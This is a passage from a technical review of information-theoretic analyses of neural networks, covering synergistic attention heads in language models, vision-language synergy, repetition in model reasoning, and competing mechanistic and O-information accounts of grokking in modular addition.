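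Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) have since obtained similar results in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They computed the same two scores while five models worked through ten school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The synergistic heads were again in the middle in Qwen3-8B, but they were in the early-to-middle layers in Qwen3-4B and covered a broad early-to-middle range in Qwen3-14B. Zhang and colleagues count the 4B and 14B results as confirmation because they require only that the synergistic heads lie away from the outermost layers. This is a much weaker prediction than a core in the middle, since most of a network's layers meet that requirement.

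### Disabling the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated heads one after another, either from the highest rank downwards or in random order, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For a response of T tokens, their measure is

divergence = (1/T) Σₜ Σₓ pₜ(x) log [pₜ(x) / qₜ(x)],

where pₜ(x) is the probability that the intact model gives to x as the next token at step t, and qₜ(x) is the probability after the ablation. Both models read the text that the intact model wrote. Otherwise a single different word early on could send the two responses in different directions and exaggerate the effect.

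Removing synergistic heads changed the predictions more than removing the same number of random heads. This divergence doesn't show whether the answers got worse, because a model that answers correctly in different words would also score high. The researchers therefore added noise to the 25 percent most synergistic heads and tested the model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, where performance also fell disproportionately.

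Zhang and colleagues found the same order of effects when they removed attention heads from Gemma3-12B-IT and tested it on GSM8K. Accuracy fell fastest when they removed the most synergistic heads first, more slowly when they removed heads in random order, and most slowly when they removed the most redundant heads first.

The results fit the theoretical expectation that synergistic information, as in an XOR gate, is easier to destroy than redundant information. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a trade-off in which redundancy provides robustness and synergy provides efficiency.

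### Training only the core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the core matters for learning. They took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model for mathematics, and trained only the synergistic half of its heads in one condition, the redundant half in another, and a random half in a third. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. They ran each condition five times, with 5,000 training steps per run.

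Training the synergistic half of the heads gave the best scores on MATH, with effect sizes of about 1.4 compared with random heads and 5.0 with redundant heads. When the researchers instead used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, the choice of heads made no difference.

An effect size expresses a difference in standard deviations. Runs that differ only in their random seed often end with similar scores, so an effect size of 5.0 shows a consistent difference, but the difference in the number of problems solved may still be small. For each run, the researchers also reported the highest benchmark score among six checkpoints. This slightly inflates the scores in every condition but does not obviously favour any of them.

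Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, which tends towards memorisation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore interpret the contrast between the two training methods as evidence that the core supports generalisation. Riedl and Rosas similarly suggest that reinforcement learning is needed to "unlock" synergistic representations. Both interpretations are plausible, but they rest on one small model and one subject.

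### Why unrelated heads can look synergistic

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues name I_min as their measure of redundancy, but Riedl and Rosas name minimum mutual information (MMI) for the same experiments. The experiments almost certainly used MMI. Rosas is an author of both papers, and the formula for I_min sums over the outcomes of a discrete target, while output lengths are continuous. The names are also easy to confuse. For example, Zhang and colleagues used the public ΦID software with MMI and a Gaussian formula for the mutual informations, but they write "I_min" next to the equation for MMI.

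This matters for interpreting the core because MMI can assign synergy to units that never interact, as in the earlier example of two independent bits. *Considering dynamical synergy and integrated information* (Varley, 2024) showed that MMI cannot distinguish an integrated system from separate parts that each predict their own next value.

Suppose two heads have nothing to do with each other. The present output length of head 1 carries a bits about its own next length, and that of head 2 carries b bits about its own, where b is no larger than a. ΦID starts by calculating how much information is redundantly available from each combination of present values about each combination of future values. Under MMI, "either head" takes the smaller of the values for the two heads:

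| Now | Next: both together | Next: head 1 | Next: head 2 | Next: either head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | a + b | a | b | b |
| Head 1 | a | a | 0 | 0 |
| Head 2 | b | 0 | b | 0 |
| Either head | b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To obtain S → S, one removes from the top-left entry everything that is available in a simpler form. Within each row, this means subtracting the entries for head 1 and head 2 from the first entry, then adding back the entry for either head, which would otherwise count twice. The four rows give b, 0, 0 and b. Combining these four results in the same way gives

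S → S = b − 0 − 0 + b = 2b.

The bottom-right entry, R → R, is 0. If each head's length has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value, and the variables are Gaussian, a and b are both 1.2 bits. The pair then gets a synergy score of 2.4 bits, which is all the information in the system, and a redundancy score of zero. (Some of the other 14 parts are negative, so the total is still correct.) Two heads that never interact would therefore look like an ideal synergistic pair.

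A head could thus rank high only because its output length changes predictably from one token to the next. This doesn't prove that the core is an artefact, since real heads are not independent of each other, but the pattern could also arise because heads in the middle layers have steadier outputs. Pairing a recording of one head with a recording of another head from a different prompt would test this. Heads in separate runs cannot interact, so any synergy between them must come from the measure. The study of AI agent groups that Riedl and Rosas discuss did control for this kind of self-prediction.

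### What the recordings leave out

Even with a better measure of redundancy, the choice of variables limits what the scores can show. The length of a head's output indicates how strongly the head writes to the residual stream but not what it writes. In the IOI task, for example, a name-mover head that copies "Mary" and one that copies "John" have opposite effects on the logit difference, but their output vectors could have the same length. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future measures should account for direction.

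The choice of time step also matters. A head's output at one token passes to later layers, where later tokens can read it through attention. At the next token, the same head reads only the output of earlier layers, so its previous output can affect it only through the word the model generates. Two heads in the same layer can likewise affect each other's next outputs only through that word. If the lengths of their outputs at one token predict the lengths at the next, the likely reason is that both steps depend on almost the same preceding text. Synergy over successive tokens is therefore a pattern in signals with common causes, and need not correspond to a computation that the heads perform together. The analysis does not follow information as it passes from layer to layer within a single token, where much of a circuit's computation happens.

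MLPs are missing as well, although they contain a large share of a transformer's parameters. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by recording the length of each whole MLP's output. Synergy then rose gradually with depth and was strongest in the later intermediate layers. When they instead recorded the length of the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, they found a clearer peak, also somewhat later than the middle. They conclude that the exact profile depends on which parts of a layer are measured. This weakens the idea of a single core at a fixed place in the network, though the outermost layers were the least synergistic in all three versions.

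Finally, the scores cover only pairs, so they can miss synergy in larger groups. A little evidence on triples comes from *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026), which used a measure from game theory to examine groups of three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 and of BERT, another transformer. The three heads together shared less information than adding up their pairs would suggest, which indicates redundancy, as the synergistic-core account predicts for a first layer. The same test would be more informative in the middle layers, where the account predicts synergy.

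### Synergy or depth?

The interventions are better evidence than the recordings, because they show that the top-ranked heads matter. Removing those heads does more damage than removing random ones, so the ranking is useful even if the explanation for it turns out to be wrong.

It is unclear whether these heads matter because they are synergistic. The top-ranked heads are mostly in the middle layers, whereas the randomly selected heads come from the whole network and the redundant heads mostly from its two ends. Any other reason for the middle layers to be important would therefore produce the same results. Comparing high-ranked and low-ranked heads within the same layers would separate the two explanations, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues do not match the random or redundant heads to the synergistic ones for depth.

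Zhang and colleagues go slightly further by excluding the first and last layers from their head ablations. But this does little to separate synergy from depth in the remaining layers, and it may have favoured their result. The outermost layers contain many redundant heads, some of which may be essential for reading the input or producing the output. Including them could have made removing redundant heads more harmful.

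Other results from the same study suggest that depth itself matters. Zhang and colleagues skipped layers and measured how much this changed what later layers wrote to the residual stream. Skipping middle layers tended to have the largest effect, even when they skipped a layer only while the model processed the prompt and restored it while the model generated its answer.

They also tested what the middle layers represent, using short sequences with the same pattern in different words. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. They trained a classifier to recognise such patterns in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The classifier worked best on the contributions of middle layers, where the word the model had just read was also harder to decode. This result is about whole layers, so it doesn't show that the synergistic heads supply the information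 about patterns, or that other heads in the same layers do not.

A comparison within layers would also help to interpret the training experiment, because reinforcement learning may work best on middle-layer heads, whatever their synergy. Both this explanation and the one based on synergy would still have to account for the lack of any difference under supervised fine-tuning.

### Layers that models can do without

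The claim that the middle layers are especially important seems to conflict with research on pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. Men and colleagues argued in ShortGPT that the layers of language models are more redundant than expected. Others have found that models can learn to skip their middle layers, or that these layers use such similar representation spaces that some can be removed. There is also evidence that early layers contribute more than middle ones.

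Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the importance of the middle layers depends on the task. In their view, these layers are not needed to map input directly to output, so they seem dispensable on simple tasks. But they are needed to combine information from different sources, which makes them critical when a task requires generalisation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the apparent redundancy in pruning studies "may be an artifact" of tests that are too easy. They cite findings that the middle layers have richer representations than the outer ones and are responsible for performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that skipping or merging layers has little effect on many tasks but a larger effect on benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH.

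This reply is reasonable. If it is right, removing the same heads should do much more damage on hard tasks than on easy ones. The six prompt categories range from correcting grammar to imagining a city in the sky, and removing synergistic heads should hardly change the model's predictions on the grammar prompts. Checking this requires separate results for each category, because an average over all the prompts cannot show the difference.

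Part of the conflict also comes from two meanings of "redundant". In pruning research, a layer is redundant if the model works about as well without it, whereas in information decomposition, two heads are redundant if they carry the same information about something. The heads in the first layers have similar output patterns and count as redundant with each other, but the model may still not work without their layer. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the first MLP was the only one whose removal seriously damaged performance on the IOI task. Conversely, a middle layer may integrate information from many sources and still be dispensable if neighbouring layers can do the same work.

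Another difference is that pruning typically removes a few entire layers, including their MLPs, while the ablations of the synergistic core remove heads from many layers at once. Both sets of findings could be correct, because a network could still work without any one middle layer if the others compensate, but fail once the most important heads are missing from all of them.

### Images and text

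Xiu and colleagues applied information decomposition at a much coarser level, treating a whole image as one source and a whole text as the other. They studied how 26 models from 11 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 90 billion parameters, answer questions about images.

They used multiple-choice questions because their method requires a limited set of possible answers. Each model answered every question three times: with image and text, with noise in place of the image, and with noise in place of the text. The noise had the same average and spread as the real inputs. Neural networks then estimated the four parts of the decomposition from the three sets of answer probabilities. The estimates did not use the correct answers, so they describe how a model reaches its answers and do not measure accuracy.

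Redundancy and information unique to the image were small throughout. The models differed mainly in synergy and in the information unique to the text, which includes what a model can guess from the question alone. Synergy's share was larger on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture. Its share was smaller on Reefknot, another test of such errors, and on the medical questions of PMC-VQA. The table shows how the measures correlated across the 26 models.

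| Dataset | Synergy and accuracy | Text-only information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Total mutual information correlated less consistently with accuracy. On POPE, for example, the correlation was only 0.16. This is a good argument for decomposing mutual information, since the total doesn't show a difference between models that matters for their performance.

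On both kinds of dataset, the InternVL and Qwen-VL models relied more on synergy, while the Gemma 3 and Cambrian models relied more on the text. Xiu and colleagues report that, within a family, accuracy and synergy tended to rise together as models got larger. InternVL2.5 gained 7.3 points of accuracy and 36.8 points of synergy between its 2-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions. But between the two smaller versions of Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy rose by 1.3 points while synergy fell by 6.3 points.

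High synergy in these experiments may mean only that the model uses the image to answer the question. The answer to a multiple-choice question depends on the question and its options. A model given only the image has no basis for choosing A or B, so the image alone can carry almost no information about the answer. Whatever the image contributes will therefore count as synergy, and a high score doesn't show how elaborately the model combines the image with the question.

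The correlation between the synergy estimate and the accuracy the model loses without the image is also weaker confirmation than it looks. The estimate already depends on how much the model's answers change when noise replaces the image, so we would expect the two to be related. Xiu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are correlational, and that replacing an image or text with noise only approximates a natural input that lacks it.

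They also used the logit lens to look for the layers where synergy arises. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, it gave no meaningful predictions at intermediate layers. In the models where it worked, synergy appeared in the middle-to-late layers, usually weakened near the end, and then rose sharply at the final layer. Text-only information peaked at the second-to-last layer.

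The final rise in synergy doesn't contradict the finding of a synergistic core, even though the late layers in that study were mostly redundant. One study measures the information that an image and a text give about an answer only when combined, and the other measures the information that pairs of heads give about their own next outputs only when combined. These two kinds of synergy can occur in different layers.

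Xiu and colleagues repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5, which has two stages. In the first, they trained only a small module that converts image features into input for the language model, and synergy stayed low. Synergy rose in the second stage, when they also trained the language model on questions about images. The decomposition thus shows when in training the model begins to use images in its answers. Accuracy alone would not show this, because it can also rise when the model gets better at guessing from the text.

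### Repetition in written reasoning

Halder and colleagues decompose the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Their method, SLIDER, analyses only this text, not the model's activations. It can therefore show that a written step repeats an earlier one, but not which components produced the repetition or whether the model needed the step to reach its answer.

The sources are the current step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. For example, if a problem asks for 3x + 2y, a first step that calculates 3x and a second that calculates 2y are largely synergistic, because the answer depends on both. A later step that repeats the sum is redundant.

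One piece of reasoning is not enough to estimate probabilities, so SLIDER has another language model rewrite the problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers but the same steps. A small text encoder converts the steps and answers into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into ten groups. The decomposition then uses only the group numbers. A step's repetition score is

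redundancy − η × max(unique information in the step, synergy),

where η is a constant of at least 1. A positive score marks the step as repetitive.

On problems where people had labelled redundant steps, the score identified them with 61.9 percent accuracy. A measure of similarity between steps reached 51.6 percent, and one based on ordinary information gain reached 48.4 percent. Distinguishing redundancy from other information therefore helps, but the score still makes many mistakes.

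The result also depends on the number of groups, much as mutual information depends on bin width. Halder and colleagues repeated one analysis with 10, 15 and 20 groups and stress that the largest component stayed the same, but a step's classification can still change. With 10 groups, the fifth step of that problem had 0.628 bits of redundancy and 0.382 bits of unique information. With their η of 1.25 for this problem, the score is 0.628 − 1.25 × 0.382 = 0.151, so the step counts as repetitive. With 20 groups, the values were 0.699 and 0.565, so the score is −0.008 and the step no longer counts as repetitive.

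Halder and colleagues also counted the repetitive steps in whole solutions. After they averaged over solutions of similar length, the count's correlation with reasoning length on GSM8K was 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. Some correlation is expected, since a solution with more steps has more opportunities to repeat itself.

They then used the count to select training data. Two models had each solved the same 1,000 problems, and the researchers varied how often they chose the more repetitive of the two solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on less repetitive solutions wrote shorter reasoning with about the same accuracy. Repetitive solutions also tend to be longer, so choosing the shorter solution each time might work just as well without the decomposition.

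## Modular addition explained in both ways

Researchers have mostly applied circuit analysis and whole-network measures to different behaviours, which makes it hard to compare what each contributes. Modular addition is an exception. Researchers have used both approaches to study small networks that learn this task, and have tried to explain the same unusual event in their training.

Modular addition wraps around, like hours on a clock. The sum of a and b modulo P is the remainder after dividing a + b by P, so 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small transformers on some of the examples from tasks like this. The networks soon memorised these examples, but their accuracy on the rest stayed near chance for thousands more training steps. Then it rose abruptly to almost 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

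### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, and it grokked after about 10,000 epochs. They concluded from its weights and activations that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle.

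For a frequency k, each number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the remainder comes out automatically. The network does this in three steps:

1. The embedding converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

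   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output matrices compare the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. The network adds up these cosines over several frequencies to get the score for c.

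For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. The second step gives a cosine of (−0.901 × −0.223) − (0.434 × −0.975) = 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4°, the angle of the number 1. The table shows the third step for the three possible frequencies.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
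| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |

Every frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, but each has different runners-up. Adding their scores therefore raises the correct answer's lead, in this case from 0.38 to 3.5. This matters more when P is larger. With P = 113, a single frequency gives its runners-up a score of 0.998.

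The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix from the MLP neurons to the output scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at these frequencies, leaving a remainder of less than 0.55 percent. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the neuron's variance.

Ablation provided the best evidence. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss rose sharply. When they instead removed all the other frequencies, the loss fell by 70 percent. The part of the computation they explain therefore does the task better than the whole network, whereas the IOI circuit achieved only 87 percent of its model's score.

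The account does not apply to every network that learns modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how later researchers obtained a qualitatively different mechanism by changing the training settings, and found that one network can contain both mechanisms.

### Two losses that follow the circuit

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how far the algorithm had developed. They called the results progress measures, meaning quantities that change gradually before an abrupt change in behaviour. One is the restricted loss, which is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output scores. It falls as the algorithm improves. The other is the excluded loss, which is the loss on the training data when the five frequencies are missing.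 It rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm instead of memorised answers. These measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Continues to fall | Drops suddenly |

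The network therefore builds the algorithm long before it can answer unseen sums. During circuit formation, the memorised answers still interfere with the output. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later removal of these answers to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. The rotation algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it once both fit the training data. In their experiments, networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

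This explains well how gradual changes inside the network can produce an abrupt change in accuracy. But both measures depend on the frequencies that the network eventually uses, which researchers can learn only by analysing the trained network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when grokking will happen.

### Synergy among clusters of neurons

Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked for a progress measure that does not require knowing the algorithm. They studied a different network, an MLP with ReLU neurons and no attention heads, which learned addition modulo 97. Both studies explain the same phenomenon, but differences between their results could come from the networks as well as from the methods.

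Clauw and colleagues grouped the 250 hidden neurons into 10 clusters and calculated the O-information of different subsets of the clusters. O-information is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. Grouping the neurons made the search manageable, because 10 clusters have 968 subsets of three or more, whereas 250 neurons have about 10⁷⁵. They used the lowest O-information they found as the measure of synergy and the highest as the measure of redundancy, and normalised each separately.

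These values describe two extreme subsets, not the whole layer, so synergy and redundancy can rise at the same time if one subset becomes more synergistic while another becomes more redundant. The two curves also have separate scales, so the point where they cross does not show when the layer changes from one kind of organisation to the other.

Over five random seeds, synergy peaked early in training, before the network generalised. Later, as test accuracy rose, synergy fell and redundancy rose. Clauw and colleagues use these changes to divide training into phases and propose that the early peak could help anticipate grokking. They also report that weight decay and the initial weights can strengthen the emergent phase. Their paper gives two different values for weight decay, 0.01 and 0.1. This is a problem for repeating the experiment, because Nanda and colleagues found that networks take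 much longer to grok when weight decay is small.

Clauw and colleagues go further and say that synergistic interactions between the neurons cause grokking. If so, the most synergistic clusters should matter much more for the task than the others. But when they compared synergistic subnetworks with the inverse subnetworks, made up of the remaining neurons, they found only a weak contrast. The experiment shows that synergistic interactions accompany grokking but doesn't establish that they cause it.

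### What each account required and what it provided

The mechanistic account required much more prior knowledge. Nanda and colleagues needed a fully trained network, a task with a known mathematical structure, and a lot of manual work. They say their progress measures are specific to small networks on this one task. The O-information requires only recorded activations, so researchers could apply it to a task whose solution they do not understand. They would still have to choose how to group the neurons.

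*Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (Sivasankar, 2026) shows how much a mechanistic measure can depend on knowing the task. The study measures how many neurons in a small transformer share the same strongest frequency. For multiplication modulo a prime, the frequencies are meaningful only if one lists the possible answers as successive powers of a suitable number, because multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. With P = 113, the neurons crossed the threshold for organisation before grokking in 15 of 20 networks when the answers were in this order, but in none when the same activations were analysed with the answers in their natural order. The O-information does not depend on the order, since relabelling the answers leaves the activations and their joint distribution unchanged.

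The O-information also seems more useful during training, because it does not depend on the final frequencies. However, a peak can be recognised only after the curve has fallen again, and a signal that comes before grokking does not necessarily predict it. In Sivasankar's experiments, all 179 networks that grokked had memorised their training data first, and on average memorisation preceded grokking by longer than any frequency measure did. Yet all the runs of a given task memorised their training data at the same checkpoint, so the time of memorisation could not be used to predict which of them would grok sooner.

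The frequency measure was hardly better. The time when the neurons became organised had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the time of grokking. An earlier version of the paper presented a similar signal as a predictor and a cause of grokking, but Sivasankar has withdrawn both claims.

A synergy peak would be a useful predictor if it came earlier in networks that grok earlier and did not appear in networks that never grok. Five seeds are too few to establish this, because even a rank correlation of 0.9 would not be significant at the 5 percent level.

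The mechanistic account explains far more about the trained network than the information-theoretic one. It shows why the network is right about sums it has never seen, what most of the neurons compute, and which changes to the network would break it. The O-information curves show that the relations between clusters changed, but not what any cluster computes. However, the mechanistic account describes the finished circuit better than the process that produces it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) criticises such accounts for not explaining why grokking takes so long.

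*Beyond Progress Measures* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that researchers in both approaches propose progress measures without explaining why they work. In the paper's theory, weight decay makes the embeddings of the numbers more uniform, but this is not enough for grokking, which also depends on which examples are used for training. Choosing those examples deliberately can limit how accurate the network ever becomes on the remaining examples.

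Gu and colleagues propose a simpler progress measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, which changes almost exactly as the test loss does. It needs no Fourier analysis, but it too requires knowing that the order of the numbers matters. Weight decay can also reduce the distance by shrinking all the embeddings, so a fall in this measure is not by itself evidence of a better arrangement.

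### The algorithm in a similar MLP

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) looks for the mechanism in a ReLU MLP with 256 hidden neurons, trained on addition modulo 97. Clauw and colleagues used almost the same kind of network, which makes the two accounts easier to compare. Swaroop's results were consistent across 15 seeds.

These networks also add by means of frequencies, but the waves have a different shape. As a function of the number a, a neuron's input weights jump between a high and a low value, in a square wave instead of a smooth cosine. In the neurons with a clear periodic pattern, the weights for a, the weights for b and the output weights all have the same frequency. Their phases, which say how far each wave is shifted, follow the rule

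output phase = phase for a + phase for b.

This rule serves the same purpose as adding angles in the transformer. Removing the neurons that had no clear pattern changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

The network needs many neurons because each one favours the correct answer only slightly on average. When many are combined, their errors largely cancel out. Swaroop built networks by hand with square-wave input weights, cosine output weights and random phases. They were right 7 percent of the time with 16 neurons, 44 percent with 64, and 98 percent with 256.

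Swaroop then tested how early the algorithm appears by replacing each neuron's weights in a trained network with ideal waves that have the same main frequency and phases. Networks trained on data with 30 percent wrong answers never generalised, but the replacement raised their accuracy on unseen sums from 0.4 to 95.8 percent. It also produced substantial accuracy in networks that had just memorised their training data, whose own accuracy on unseen sums was still close to zero. A control with random weights ruled out the possibility that the procedure was supplying the algorithm by itself.

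Grokking in these networks therefore seems to sharpen an algorithm that is already largely present when memorisation is complete, which agrees with the circuit formation phase in the transformer. However, the test depends on knowing what the ideal waves look like, so it shows only that the weights contain enough information to reconstruct the algorithm. The network may not yet be able to use it.

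### Is grokking a shift from redundancy to synergy?

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a transition from redundancy to synergy. They reason that if a single unit carries some information about the answer, a small change to its weights improves the output, so training will make that change. But if only a combination of units carries the information, changing any one of them barely improves the output until the others are in place. Training should therefore produce redundant representations first, and synergistic ones only when it reaches the right combination of weights.

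They predict that redundancy dominates during memorisation and that synergy abruptly becomes dominant when test accuracy jumps. The conjecture would be confirmed if the O-information of the hidden layer changed from positive to negative during the jump, and if penalising synergy delayed grokking. It would be refuted if the O-information drifted smoothly along with training accuracy.

Riedl and Rosas cite the experiment by Clauw and colleagues as partial support for the conjecture. The early synergy peak does fit the idea that combinations of neurons matter. But at the point where the simplest version of the conjecture predicts a rise in synergy, the experiment found a fall in synergy and a rise in redundancy. This does not strictly refute the conjecture, because the experiment tracked the two extreme subsets and not the O-information of the whole layer.

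The task itself is synergistic. XOR is addition modulo 2, and the same reasoning applies to larger moduli. Over the full table, neither a nor b alone gives any information about the sum, but together they determine it. With P = 113, all 6.82 bits of information about the sum are therefore synergistic.

However, memorisation also requires synergy. In a training set with 30 percent of the pairs, each value of a occurs with about 34 values of b. Knowing a therefore narrows the sum from 113 possibilities to about 34, which gives 1.74 bits of information about the sum, and the same is true of b. Redundancy minus synergy is then 1.74 + 1.74 − 6.82 = −3.34 bits, so at least 3.3 bits must be synergistic under any definition without negative parts. A network that has memorised its training set must combine the two numbers to reproduce these answers. A shift from redundancy to synergy at grokking would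 therefore have to concern the relations between hidden units, not how the output depends on the two inputs.

The rotation algorithm gives a reason to expect the opposite shift for the hidden units. Because 113 is prime, the cosine and sine of the summed angle at any one of the five frequencies are enough in principle to identify the answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks with cosine weights and suitably related phases. As the number of hidden neurons grows, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1, whatever nonzero frequencies the neurons have. A large group of neurons with a single frequency would therefore be enough to give the correct answer with high probability.

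A trained network that uses several frequencies has several groups of neurons that each carry much the same information about the answer. Their values are only approximate, so combining the groups still helps to separate the correct answer from its runners-up, but the groups overlap far more than they complement each other. On this explanation, a network that learns to add must combine a and b synergistically and then represents the result redundantly, which would account for the rising redundancy in the MLP. Sorting the neurons by frequency before calculating the O-information would test this.

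The evidence on timing also counts against the proposed mechanism. If the weights already encode most of the algorithm when memorisation is complete, as Swaroop found, then training does not discover the right combination of weights at the moment of the jump. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also supports this, using a measure called the critical dimension, which falls as a network learns useful representations. In every combination of task and model, roughly 20 to 80 percent of the fall on training data and 5 to 50 percent of the fall on test data came before grokking began. This suggests that useful representations start to form before grokking, although the O-information could still change sharply, since one measure can jump while another changes gradually.

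### Later experiments on emergence and compression

The result closest to the conjecture comes from a different task. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the next step of time series from systems such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. The network has 500 recurrent neurons with fixed random connections, and only the layers after them learn. A three-dimensional summary V of the first learned layer serves as the whole, and the fixed neurons Yᵢ serve as the parts. The measure of emergence is

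Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Yᵢ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

which compares how well the summary predicts its own next value with how well the neurons predict it separately. It fell at first and then rose during what Rajpal and Goodman call the generalisation phase. Networks whose summaries were more predictable, and whose single neurons predicted them less well, also made smaller errors on unfamiliar systems.

This resembles the predicted shift towards synergy, but when several neurons share information, the formula subtracts it once for each of them, up to 500 times. Ψ can therefore rise because the neurons became less redundant as predictors of the summary, without any increase in synergy. The calculation also assumes Gaussian variables, so it captures only linear relationships. The network's prediction error fell steadily throughout, so it did not show the long delay and sudden jump of modular addition. Rajpal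 and Goodman say it is unclear whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

Testing the conjecture also requires an intervention, and *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports one on a different quantity, spectral entropy. Spectral entropy is high when a network's activations vary in many directions and low when they vary in only a few, and it normally falls before grokking. To prevent this fall, the experimenters replaced 10 percent of each example's representation with that of another example at every training step. Grokking came 5,020 steps later on average (p = 0.044), although all ten seeds still grokked.

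The paper concludes that the fall in entropy drives generalisation. But mixing in another example also makes the correct answer harder to read from the representation, which could slow learning for reasons unrelated to entropy. An experiment that penalised synergy would face the same difficulty, so it would need a comparison penalty that disrupted training just as much without affecting synergy.

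Any such test also has to follow the network long enough, because a single measurement at the time of grokking can miss differences that appear later. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) measured the effective rank of the embeddings, roughly the number of directions they use, in MLPs trained on modular arithmetic. Two networks with different limits on the size of their weights had almost the same effective rank at grokking, about 46 and 48. After much longer training, the first, which had only partly generalised, was still at about 42, while the second had fallen to about 12.

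The timing of this compression also depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, 87 percent of the compression was complete by the time of grokking. The figure fell to 25 percent when Truong added layer normalisation alone. For the MLP, it was 66 percent. The phases that Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer therefore cannot simply be matched to those that Clauw and colleagues found in an MLP. Researchers would have to calculate the O-information and the restricted and excluded losses at the same checkpoints of a single network to learn whether the synergy peak coincides with circuit formation.

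## Whether information that is present is information that is used

Swaroop's networks had most of the addition algorithm in their weights before they could use it to add. Activations can likewise contain information that the rest of the network does not use. Interventions can show whether it is used, but a large network has too many units and combinations of units to test. In a brain, interventions are also difficult and sometimes irreversible. An observational measure would therefore be useful if it could predict which interventions will change behaviour.

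### Following a message through a network

In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) treat a brain or an artificial network as a graph whose nodes compute functions and whose edges carry the results. They pick a variable M, the "message", and try to trace it from input to output along an unbroken path.

The obvious definition is that an edge carries the message if its signal has some mutual information with M. XOR shows why this fails. If M is a fair coin, and one edge carries an unrelated random bit K while another carries M XOR K, neither edge alone has any information about M. The message would seem to vanish at this layer and reappear at the next. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover therefore count an edge E as having M-information flow if it is informative to someone who already knows some set E′ of other edges in the layer:

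I(M; X(E) | X(E′)) > 0 for at least one set E′,

where X stands for the signals on the edges. Both edges in the example qualify, because each provides 1 bit to someone who knows the other.

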